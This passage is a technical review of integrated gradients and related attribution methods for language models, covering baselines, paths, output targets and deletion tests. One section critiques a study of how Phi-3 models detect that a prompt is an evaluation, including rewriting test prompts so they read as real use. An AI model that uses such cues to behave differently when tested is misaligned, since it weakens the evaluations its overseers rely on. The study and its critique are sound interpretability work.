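*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) used a test with a better-defined right answer. It trained text classifiers on data with artificial tokens that determined the label, then checked whether attribution methods ranked those tokens highest. For BERT, an older language model, the L2 norm of the plain gradient ranked the right tokens highest at least 99 percent of the time in seven of nine tests. The mean of the gradient scored only 34 to 46 percent. That low score does not count against summing integrated gradients, because the mean of a plain gradient describes what happens if every number in an embedding rises by the same amount, which is unlike adding a word. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the actual change in that number before summing. However, the best configuration of integrated gradients still did much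 worse on BERT than the gradient norm, so the norm may be the better tool for finding tokens to which a model is unusually sensitive.

Published scores can be hard to interpret because papers often leave out whether positive and negative contributions were kept separate, as Madsen and colleagues point out. Readers may have to check the code to find out.

### Word pieces, special tokens and colours

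In the prompt about Dave from Palm Coast, used in Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, the tokenizer can split "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and separate scores for these pieces mean little. If the scores are sums, adding them together preserves completeness. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that L1 norms and squared L2 norms can also be added across pieces. Ordinary L2 norms can't, because their total generally differs from the norm for the whole word. In the invented example, the L2 norms of "Bl" and "and" add up to 1.14, while the norm of all six numbers together is 0.81.

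The same addition gives scores for sentences and paragraphs, but it favours long ones. An instruction of ten tokens with 0.1 each gets a score of 1.0 and outranks a single word with 0.8. Averaging would reduce the instruction to 0.1, which seems too harsh if all ten tokens were needed. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, choose a middle course. They study the working that a model writes before its final answer, and divide each segment's total by the square root of its number of tokens $N$:

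$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |s_n|}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n s_n\right|}{\sum_n |s_n|}$$

The first formula uses absolute values because a passage that lowers the probability of the correct answer may still matter, for example a wrong attempt that the model goes on to correct. Absolute values discard the sign of each token's score, and the second formula recovers some of that information. It gives 1 if all the scores have the same sign and 0 if they cancel. The restaurant review has a strength of 1.43 but a consistency of only 0.125, because "Bland" nearly offsets the other words.

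A chat system also surrounds the user's text with tokens that the user never sees, such as a start-of-text marker, markers for each speaker's turn, and standing instructions. These tokens can receive a large share of the attribution. *Jacobian Scopes* reports that integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives disproportionately high scores to the earliest tokens. Captum's tutorial skips the start marker. Skipping it makes the heatmap easier to read, but the visible scores no longer add up to the change in output unless the software also reports the total for the hidden tokens.

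Hiding the scores of standing instructions is different from holding the instructions fixed. When the software only hides the scores, the instructions' embeddings still change from their baseline values to their real ones along with the user's text. To hold the instructions fixed, the software uses their real embeddings in the baseline too, so they stay the same along the whole path and score zero. Fixing them can change the scores of the user's text, just as "good" went from 0 to −1 when the baseline contained "not". It measures what the user's text contributes given the instructions, which is what most prompt engineers want to know.

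Normalising the scores, or rescaling them to a common total, causes problems when some are positive and others negative. The review's scores add up to 0.4, so dividing by the total would give "friendly" 300 percent of the credit and "Bland" −350 percent. Dividing by the total of the absolute scores, 3.2, gives more readable shares of about 38 and −44 percent, but these no longer show how much the output changed.

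Displaying the scores as colours rescales them again. Captum shows zero as white, positive scores in blue and negative scores in red, and sets the ends of the scale by the largest absolute score. A prompt whose largest score is 0.02 therefore looks as vivid as one whose largest score is 2. Google's prompt-debugging tool lets users adjust the colour intensity. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments look more important than their scores indicate because they fill more of the screen, though this was not a major problem in informal trials.

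### Choosing the target output

Current work uses several targets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains an output token's logit. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides credit among a model's layers, explains the token's probability, and Captum's gradient methods explain its log-probability. When a question has two possible answers, the target is often the difference between their logits.

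A toy vocabulary of three words, "golf", "hiking" and "the", makes the differences visible. Suppose all three have a logit of 0 at the baseline. In the prompt, "interests" raises the logits of "golf" and "hiking" by 4 each, and "lawyer" raises the logit of "golf" by 1. Both effects grow in proportion along the path. The integrated gradients scores are then:

| Target output | "interests" | "lawyer" | Sum |
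|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "golf" | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Log-probability of "golf" | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Probability of "golf" | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Logit of "golf" minus logit of "hiking" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By logit, "interests" is four times as important as "lawyer". By log-probability it comes second. The reason is that the log-probability of an answer $y$ compares its logit with those of all its competitors:

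$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial u_y}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial u_k}{\partial x}$$

Raising "golf" and "hiking" together takes probability only from "the", so once "the" is unlikely, "interests" can add little more. In the last row, "interests" contributes nothing because it does not favour golf over hiking.

Probability and log-probability also have different gradients, since the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. At a single point, the factor $p$ is the same for every word, so the ranking stays the same. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points, and $p$ changes from one to the next, so parts of the path where the answer is already fairly probable count for more when the score is a probability. The same reasoning applies to probabilities and logits in a classifier with two labels. It explains why Bastings and colleagues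 found that switching between the two changed the results for integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods. In one test on toxic comments, the share of planted tokens that integrated gradients found fell from 0.69 with logits to 0.27 with probabilities.

#### Why this answer and not that one?

Yin and Neubig introduced contrastive attribution to language models, using three simpler scores: the gradient norm, gradient times input, and the effect of erasing a word. The method extends easily to integrated gradients because they are linear, provided that the dimensions are summed. To use a norm instead, one has to subtract the two sets of attributions first, because the difference between two norms is a different quantity.

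The logit difference also equals the difference in log-probability, since the normalising term in softmax is the same for both answers and cancels. A word with a score of 1 is therefore credited with multiplying the odds between the two answers by about 2.7.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". On GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive scores agreed with the known evidence better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. The advantage was usually larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word. Contrastive explanations also helped people guess which of two words the model would choose. These results support contrastive targets for narrow questions, but the analyst has to pick the alternative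 word. If the model would never have produced that word, the scores may mostly reflect why it is implausible.

### Answers of many tokens

An answer of 15 tokens gives 15 sets of scores. Captum computes integrated gradients for each answer token in turn, with the earlier answer tokens in the model's input, and discards any scores for those earlier tokens. It then adds up each prompt token's scores over the whole answer. This is a principled rule for log-probabilities, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

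$$\log p(y_1, \ldots, y_m \mid X) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p(y_k \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

Because integrated gradients is linear, the summed scores explain the log-probability of the whole answer. Token probabilities are multiplied, not added, so summing their scores would not explain the answer's probability. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, users can choose to explain probabilities or log-probabilities with its removal-based methods, but only log-probabilities with its gradient methods.

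The tutorial applies integrated gradients to the prompt about Dave and the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Captum adds up the scores for all the answer's tokens, and the prompt token with the highest total is "lives", which has no obvious connection to golf or cooking. The total mixes scores for the choice of hobbies with scores for the choice of commas and "and".

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, combine the scores differently. For each answer token $k$ they rescale the prompt tokens' scores to add up to 1, then take a weighted sum over a sample of $M$ answer tokens, normally five:

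$$\text{importance}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k \, \frac{s_{ik}}{\sum_j s_{jk}}$$

One version spaces the five tokens evenly through the answer and weights them equally. The other uses the five tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, weighted by those probabilities. In one example, the prompt is "info about US basketball team", and "info" has a score of 0.16 for the second answer token. The first answer token accounts for 0.14 of the total, so rescaling the prompt words' scores raises "info" to 0.16/0.86, or 0.19. The rescaling gives every sampled token the same total contribution before weighting, even one that depended almost entirely on earlier parts of the answer.

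Dong and colleagues justify the second version by suggesting that a confident model probably understands the prompt better. But a token can also be probable because the earlier tokens in the answer leave few alternatives. In an example from *IG-Lens*, the tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". After "The capital of Vietnam is H", "anoi" is close to certain, so weighting by confidence is likely to favour it over "H", even though the model selects the city when it produces "H".

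Confidence weighting performed better than equal weighting in their tests on Llama 2. In sentiment classification, replacing the highest-scoring words changed the answer in 68 percent of cases, against 32 percent for the lowest-scoring words. With equal weights, the figures were 55 and 36 percent. However, they had told the model to reply only "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE", so this is little evidence about long answers. In a second test, they added "Give a short answer" to prompts. The instruction's importance correlated only weakly with how much shorter the answer became (0.28, or 0.25 with equal weights).

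#### What averaging loses

Averaging over output tokens can understate the importance of a prompt word that decides one crucial token and has no effect on the rest. If "vegetarian" scores 3 for one token of a 30-token menu and 0 for the others, its average is 0.1, and a word that scores 0.2 for every token ranks above it. Positive and negative effects can also cancel when they are added. In the Shapley scores for the prompt about Dave, "Palm Coast" had the strongest effect on both golf and hiking, but in opposite directions. Its total over all three activities is −0.065, the closest to zero of the five parts of the prompt.

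A prompt word's influence is also easy to miss when it passes through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose a prompt says that Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" before concluding "10". If the analyst explains only the "10", most of the credit may go to the "12" and almost none to the 3 and the 4. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the credit back to the prompt. For each generated token, they set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Then they pass each generated token's credit on to the tokens that influenced it. If 0.8 of the credit for "10" goes to "12" and 0.2 to the 2, and the credit for "12" is split equally between the 3 and the 4, then the 3 and the 4 end up with 0.4 each and the 2 with 0.2.

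Across several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this improved faithfulness by up to 40 percent on average over methods that add up direct influence alone. Walker and Ewetz dropped negative scores because passing them along the chain produced unstable sizes and flipping signs. As a result, their version can't show when a prompt word made the answer less likely.

### The settings of one study: evaluation awareness in Phi-3

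*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, September 2026) involves all these choices. The study applied integrated gradients to two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium, to examine how small language models recognise that a prompt comes from a test and not from a real user.

Another language model wrote 300 prompts for them, some resembling test items and some resembling real requests. One test item asks for the probability of drawing a heart from a deck of cards, with options A to D. Its counterpart comes from a developer who is checking an exercise for a tutoring app. Singh and Chaudhary placed each prompt inside instructions that told the model to answer with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Their settings were as follows:

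| Step | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target output | difference between the logits of the two answers |
| Baseline | all-zero embeddings |
| Points on the path | 50 |
| Dimensions | summed, keeping the sign |
| Instructions | gradients set to zero, so only the prompt inside them gets scores |
| Combining prompts | scores pooled by token; tokens seen fewer than three times dropped |

The top 5 percent of tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 percent in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model reacts to a few formatting features, such as multiple-choice markers, while the larger one uses the whole context.

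The contrastive target suits a question with two answers, but a positive score means only that a token favoured "Evaluation" over "Deployment" when the model had to choose. It doesn't show that the token would make the model suspect a test without being asked. Setting the instructions' gradients to zero removes their scores, but their embeddings still change along the path, so part of each remaining score comes from points where the question is only partly present.

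The comparison of 70 and 45 percent is even less reliable. Each share depends on whether the total adds up absolute scores or lets positive and negative scores cancel. Pooling by token could also make attribution in a context-sensitive model look less concentrated than it is, because a token that favours "Evaluation" in one prompt and "Deployment" in another partly cancels out. The zero baseline may distribute attribution differently in the two models.

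Singh and Chaudhary also had a language model rewrite 200 test-like prompts, drawing on phrases that had scored towards "Deployment". Rewriting alone changed the answer for 59.5 percent of the prompts on Phi-3 Mini and 48 percent on Phi-3 Medium, which fits the idea that the smaller model relies more on format. But the rewriting changed names, tone and framing at once, and its instructions banned testing language regardless of its scores. To find out whether the highest-scoring tokens were responsible, one would have to change only those tokens.

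## What stands in for a missing word: baselines and paths

Integrated gradients compares a prompt with a baseline in which the words are absent. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Black is zero on the brightness scale, and a black image is a valid picture, as are the darkened versions between it and the photograph. But black is not neutral for a network. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) gave a black image to DETR, a model that locates objects in pictures, and the model still returned boxes and class scores. They conclude that analysts should fix the baseline at the input and treat whatever output it produces as the zero point.

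Text has no such scale, and no ordinary token means "there is no word here". Deleting the word doesn't help, because the formula needs a baseline with as many embeddings as the prompt, so the analyst has to put some list of numbers in each position. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives the first four options below. A fifth option is a single space.

| Baseline at each position | What the word is compared with | Main difficulty |
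|---|---|---|
| All zeros | a list of numbers that usually belongs to no token | the model never met it in training |
| Padding token | the filler that brings short texts up to a common length | models normally ignore padding, so its embedding may be untrained |
| Mask token | an unknown word | most models that write text have no such token |
| Average embedding | the middle of the vocabulary | it is not a token, and rare tokens count as much as common ones |
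| Single space | blank text | a long row of separate spaces is unusual and may suggest code or a table |

### The case for zeros

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that carries no signal of its own and whose output is near zero, so that the scores explain the prediction itself. For text they recommended all-zero embeddings. They accepted that these are not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values, so that in the limit a word of no importance would have an embedding of zero.

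Whether the output is near zero depends on the target. The layers of Llama models have no constant terms, so an all-zero input stays zero through every layer and every logit is exactly 0. Every answer then has the same probability, which is close to zero. But the log-probability, which Captum uses as the target, is far below zero, so the baseline fails the requirement in that case.

The argument about short embeddings is weaker. A word's embedding has the same length in every prompt, but the word's importance varies with the prompt and the target. In the prompt about Dave, "lawyer" mattered a good deal for golf and hardly at all for cooking. At best, length could show how much a word matters on average.

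Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, ran a rough test comparing the norm of the gradient with gradient times input, which also takes the embedding's length into account. Gradient times input did no better. They suggest that length mostly reflects context-independent facts about a word, such as its frequency. Their prompts consisted largely of letters, digits and random words, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary prose. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that zero could happen to lie close to a word with a specific meaning.

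### Comparing baselines by experiment

Enguehard preferred the mask token as the baseline. Models of the BERT family learn to fill in masked words, so the mask's embedding should be roughly equally close to every word, whereas an untrained padding embedding could be anywhere. He tested both baselines on sentiment classifiers by removing the 20 percent of words with the highest scores and measuring how much the probability of the predicted label dropped. For integrated gradients on sentences from film reviews, switching from padding to mask increased the drop from 0.251 to 0.445 on DistilBERT, from 0.227 to 0.405 on RoBERTa and from 0.235 to 0.345 on BERT. Gradient times input, which has no baseline, stayed at 0.112 on DistilBERT, so the test had not become easier.

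Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found the opposite with another model built on RoBERTa, which rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The mask was consistently the worst baseline on four collections of texts, though not by much. Zeros, padding and the average embedding did about equally well. The researchers chose zeros because the model's output with that baseline was closest to zero at nearly every text length.

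The preference for masks therefore doesn't carry over even between two models of the same family. For models that write text, the choice is usually between zero embeddings and padding. Ye and colleagues compared them on Google's Gemma-2-2B, and zeros did better on all six tasks. Zeros remain common in current work, including Singh and Chaudhary's study of evaluation awareness. The experimental results for zeros are a better reason to use them than the 2017 argument.

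### Between two embeddings

Integrated gradients also evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the prompt. The model is trained only on embeddings from its embedding table, which doesn't include half the embedding of "good" or the point halfway between "good" and a mask. The gradient can still be computed at these points, but training doesn't ensure that it reflects how the model handles language.

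#### Discretized integrated gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. The path starts at the word's embedding and works back towards the baseline:

1. Find the words whose embeddings are nearest to the current one.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" version takes the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 3.
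3. Check each dimension of the anchor. If its value lies between the current value and the baseline value, keep it. Otherwise, replace it with the current value moved a fraction $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of points.
4. Use the adjusted embedding as the next point on the path, and repeat the search from the anchor.

Suppose the word's embedding is (4.0, 2.0), the baseline is (0, 0) and $m$ is 10. If the anchor is (3.5, 2.3), its first number lies between 4.0 and 0, so it stays. Its second number does not lie between 2.0 and 0, so 1.8 replaces it. The next point is (3.5, 1.8), which is near a real word but not on it.

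The score then adds up gradients multiplied by steps of unequal size:

$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\left(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\right)$$

Completeness still holds in principle, because a function's changes along any continuous path from baseline to input add up to the same total. The approximation can differ from that total if the steps are large.

Sanyal and Ren tested three BERT-type models on three sets of film reviews, using padding as the baseline. With the greedy version of their method, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229 for DistilBERT on one set. Masking the highest-scored words lowered the log-probability of the predicted label by 1.22, compared with 0.95 for ordinary integrated gradients. They report better results in all nine combinations of model and dataset except RoBERTa on long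 IMDB reviews.

When Enguehard repeated the comparison with a mask baseline, ordinary integrated gradients scored better on the same measure in all nine cases. Keeping the path near real words had helped when the baseline was poor, but it did not remove the need for a better baseline.

#### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard's own method addresses a different problem. Integrated gradients moves every word at once, so the intermediate inputs may amount to a sentence with a different meaning, even if each point is close to some word. Sequential integrated gradients changes one word at a time. To score word $i$, it uses a baseline $\bar{x}^i$ that is identical to the prompt except for a mask at position $i$:

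$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}^i_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\right)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

Here $j$ runs over the dimensions of the word's embedding. Completeness now holds separately for each word:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The word scores no longer add up to the difference between the prompt and a fully masked text. In the "not good" example, they would add up to −3 instead of −1.

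The right-hand side of this equation is the effect of masking one word, which you can compute by running the model once more, without gradients or a path. Enguehard divides all the scores by a common factor, but this doesn't change their ranking. Apart from integration error, sequential integrated gradients therefore ranks words the same way as masking them one at a time, but takes more computation.

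The method's good results are less surprising in this light, since the test also masks words. It caused a larger fall in log-probability than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On BERT with short review sentences, for example, the fall was 1.19, compared with 0.98 for ordinary integrated gradients. Aghababaei and colleagues, using zeros instead of masks, found an improvement only on texts of up to about ten tokens, and only on one of their two measures. The method took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients.

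Both methods come from work on classifiers that label a finished text. They are mainly of historical interest for prompts, since the models that answer prompts seldom have a mask token.

### How many points are enough?

Integration error is the difference between the true integral and the sum that the software computes. The completeness check from the "not good" example estimates it, here as a share of the true total:

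$$\text{relative error} = \left|\frac{\sum_i a_i - \left(F(x) - F(x')\right)}{F(x) - F(x')}\right|$$

The check has to use the signed attributions $a_i$, before taking any norm. If the outputs for the prompt and the baseline are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so the absolute gap is more informative. A small gap doesn't guarantee that each word's score is accurate, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

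Aghababaei and colleagues tried 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 points and found that the error fell little beyond about 300. Their word-removal results hardly changed from 50 points upwards. Similarly, in Enguehard's tests on BERT, going from 50 to 250 points reduced the completeness gap from 0.304 to 0.055 but changed the fall in log-probability only from 0.981 to 0.999. More points make the scores more accurate as integrals, but the remaining weaknesses come from the baseline and the path.

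These were fairly small classifiers, and 50 points may not be enough for every model. Language models rescale the numbers at each position to a standard size before each layer processes them. A one-number version of this step is

$$n(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 0.0001}}$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $n$ rises from 0 to almost exactly 1, but most of the rise happens before $x$ reaches 0.02. If an analyst adds up the gradients at 20 points (0.05, 0.10, ..., 1.00), the total is 0.046 instead of 1. With 1,000 points, it is about 0.95. The error may be far smaller in a real network, which has many such steps and other connections that bypass them. Still, the example shows why analysts should check completeness for each new model and not rely on a customary number of points.

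### Six current models

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with simpler methods on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used two tasks, with 1,000 passages for each. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, a word that people can guess only from the whole passage. In the other task, the model is given a German passage and most of its English translation, and predicts the last English word.

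For each passage, they replaced the highest-scored 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. They combined the three falls into one number, with more negative values indicating better importance scores. They ran integrated gradients with a zero baseline and 20 points along the path, and took the L2 norm over dimensions.

The comparison includes three of the paper's own methods, each of which needs a single backward pass. Semantic Scope is the norm of the gradient of the correct word's logit. The other two don't use the correct word. Fisher Scope measures a token's influence on the model's final vector along the direction that most changes the full set of next-word probabilities. Temperature Scope measures the token's influence on the length of that vector, which controls how confident the model is.

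| Model and task | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
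| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
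| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Integrated gradients always beat random scores. It clearly lost to gradient times input in six rows, roughly tied in five and won in one, translation with Gemma-3 4B. The best of the three new methods significantly outperformed the better of the two older ones in ten rows. The methods that ignore the correct word did surprisingly well in a test about that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole set of probabilities are also the ones that likely predictions depend on.

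When they repeated the test with padding embeddings in place of zeros, integrated gradients no longer won on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it scored −0.42 and gradient times input scored −0.43. They had suggested that Gemma's unusual arrangement of attention layers might explain the win, but the win seems to depend on deleting tokens with zeros, the same vectors that served as the baseline. The worst loss for integrated gradients, a gap of 0.87 on LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, became a lead of 0.01. The Llama results are more robust. With padding, integrated gradients still lost on the 3B model, scoring −0.77 against −1.32 for gradient times input on LAMBADA and −0.70 against −1.02 on translation.

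#### What goes wrong along the path

Liu and colleagues blame the part of the path near the baseline, where the input is unlike any text. In their appendix, they examine a sentence for which the model predicts "liberal". The plain gradient highlights the word "Columbia", while integrated gradients assigns most of the importance to the earliest tokens.

To find out why, they plotted the size of each token's gradient at several points on the path. When the embeddings were at about 1 percent of their real values, the gradients were large at the first few positions and fell off roughly exponentially after that. They connect this with attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first tokens, whatever those tokens are. Further along the path, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and". The pattern approached that of the plain gradient only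 near the real prompt. The early gradients were also the largest, so they dominated the sum.

The rescaling of embeddings described above would help explain why gradients are so large near zero. But the appendix shows the distortion for only one sentence, and the benchmark results don't suggest that it's equally harmful everywhere. On the two Qwen models, integrated gradients and gradient times input were within 0.01 of each other in every test, although both model families process the same kind of unnatural input.

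The benchmark's settings could also explain the result. Its 20 points began at 5 percent of the real embeddings, so the sums never included the point at 1 percent, where the distortion was so clear. If the output changes quickly below 5 percent, the scores could be missing much of their total. A completeness check would help separate this integration error from the effect of unnatural inputs. The L2 norm may also contribute, because it gives a high score to a token whose large attributions have opposite signs. The comparison is good evidence against this common configuration on Llama models, but less clear evidence against integrated gradients in general.

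### Which example taught the model the rule?

Ye and colleagues raised a similar worry about in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They wrote puzzles in which every example but one fits two rules. For instance, "aa" becomes "aaaa" whether the rule is to add two letters or to double them. If another example turns "vvv" into "vvvvv", the rule must be to add two. A good attribution method should give that example one of the two highest scores. With ten examples, this would happen by chance 20 percent of the time.

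The study tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, after training them on the puzzles. The results include only questions that the models answered correctly. Removing each example in turn worked best overall. Of the three gradient methods, the gradient norm was usually the best and integrated gradients was consistently the worst. Gradient methods generally did worse on larger models, but on Gemma-2-2B they held up or improved when the prompt contained 50 or 100 examples.

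Their explanation is that the path may change the task. For a single word such as "excellent", the path from zero might pass through something like "okay" and "good". But ten examples scaled partway to zero may no longer define the same rule, or any rule, so the gradients there would describe a different problem from the one the model solved.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the other methods scored the correct answer against the answer the wrong rule would give, while integrated gradients used the probability of the correct answer alone. Bastings and colleagues had found that probabilities could be a poor target for integrated gradients.

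The puzzles also have a more general weakness. In one puzzle, Gemma-2-2B still answered 98 percent of questions correctly without the decisive example when the true rule was to pick a letter by its position, but only 0.5 percent when the rule was to pick the odd one out. The model evidently picked by position by default. When that was the true rule, the decisive example may have had little influence on the answer. If so, a method that correctly gave it a low score would have failed the test.

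Datta, Wang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in their 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that the scores reliably capture how much individual examples influence a prediction. Later examples generally scored higher, which agrees with methods that don't use gradients. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite bias, towards early tokens, in their sentence, so that bias is probably not a fixed property of the method.

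The two studies of in-context learning can both be right, because following each example's influence is a different task from finding the example that logically settles a rule. The negative result also covers only artificial puzzles, with a zero or padding baseline and a target without a contrast, so the method could still work well on other tasks and with other settings. Datta and colleagues say their own results indicate which prompt formats suit the method best.

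### Models trained with gaps

A more basic objection to all these baselines is that the model never learned to handle the inputs they create. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, argues that the effect of removing a token is meaningful only if the model was trained on inputs with missing tokens. Otherwise, the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates to strange inputs and may have little to do with the word's role.

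Guide Labs built its own model, Steerling-8B, to meet this condition. The model is trained to fill in masked tokens, with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked in each block of text, so it learns to treat the mask as a sign that information is missing. The company has an interest in showing that ordinary models lack this property, but its argument is sound here. Adding a mask token to a finished chat model would not help, because the token's embedding would be as untrained as the padding token's. Madsen and colleagues had earlier used masks during fine-tuning, which gives a model a similar property with less training.

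Even a mask token that the model was trained on changes what the score means. The model may predict the hidden word from the rest of the text, so the score measures what the word adds to the information its neighbours already provide. If only "upon" is masked in "once upon a time", the model can probably restore it, so "upon" may get a score near zero even though the phrase would be wrong without it.

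Using a mask as the baseline doesn't solve the problem with the path either, because the model was trained on the mask and on "good" but not on the points between their embeddings. Guide Labs avoids this problem by defining a token's score without a path, as the answer's logit with the token present minus its logit with the token masked.

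## Deleting words: a rival score and a test of faithfulness

Guide Labs compares the answer's logit with and without a token. An engineer can make a similar comparison without access to a model's internals by changing a word in the prompt, running the model again and seeing how the answer changes. With many commercial models this is the only option, because the companies do not provide the gradients that integrated gradients needs. Researchers also delete words to check scores that came from gradients.

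### Masking the words of a system prompt

Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, score the words of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before each user's message. They replace one word at a time with an underscore. "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" becomes "_ concisely and always suggest using Python", then "Answer _ and always suggest using Python", and so on. Their target is a property of the text that the model writes, such as its length, and not the probability of a particular answer. The score of word $k$ is the average size of the change in that property:

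$$w(k) = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left| f(m(s, u_j)) - f(m(s_k, u_j)) \right|$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $s_k$ is the same prompt with word $k$ masked, and $u_j$ is one of $M$ user messages. $m$ is the model's answer, and $f$ measures the property. The model generates $N$ answers for each combination. A word can have separate scores for the length of the answers, how easy they are to read and how closely they keep to a topic.

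To test the method, Hackmann and colleagues added instructions such as "Give a detailed answer" to system prompts such as "You are a surgeon". They compared the effect of the whole instruction with the highest score of any word in it. The two were positively correlated for every combination of model, dataset, instruction and property, though they had few results for one of the two models, Llama 2 13B. The highest word score was usually larger than the effect of the whole instruction, which they attribute to words with opposite effects. The main exception was "Respond in the form of a long story" with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the whole instruction usually changed the length of the answers more than any single word did, probably because of the combined effect of "long" and "story". Masking one word at a time can't measure combined effects like this one or that of "not good".

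Chance variation is a more serious problem. The model's answers differed from run to run, and the formula adds up absolute differences, so random variation raises every score. Suppose that masking "Answer" has no effect and answer lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 words. Two answers to the same prompt then differ by about 56 words on average, so this irrelevant word gets a score of about 56. Generating more answers makes that figure more precise but does not bring it closer to zero. Taking the highest of several scores raises the number again, which could explain why single words so often seemed to matter more than whole instructions. Some of the correlation may also be due to chance, because a prompt with unpredictable answers would have high values on both measures.

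### "Think" or "step-by-step"?

Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to a question often improves a model's answer. To find out which words in such phrases matter, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, developed the ZIP score (Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation). "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. The calculation has four steps:

1. GPT-4 suggests replacements for a word. Some are synonyms and others are co-hyponyms, meaning words from the same category, as "cat" and "dog" are both animals. The researchers also try leaving the word out.
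2. Software discards variants whose meaning is too far from the original prompt, and GPT-4 discards those that are ungrammatical or make no sense. About nine variants per word remain.
3. The model answers each question with the original prompt and with every variant.
4. The score is the percentage of cases in which the answer changes.

In symbols, for $N$ questions and $k$ variants $P_{ij}$ of the prompt $P$,

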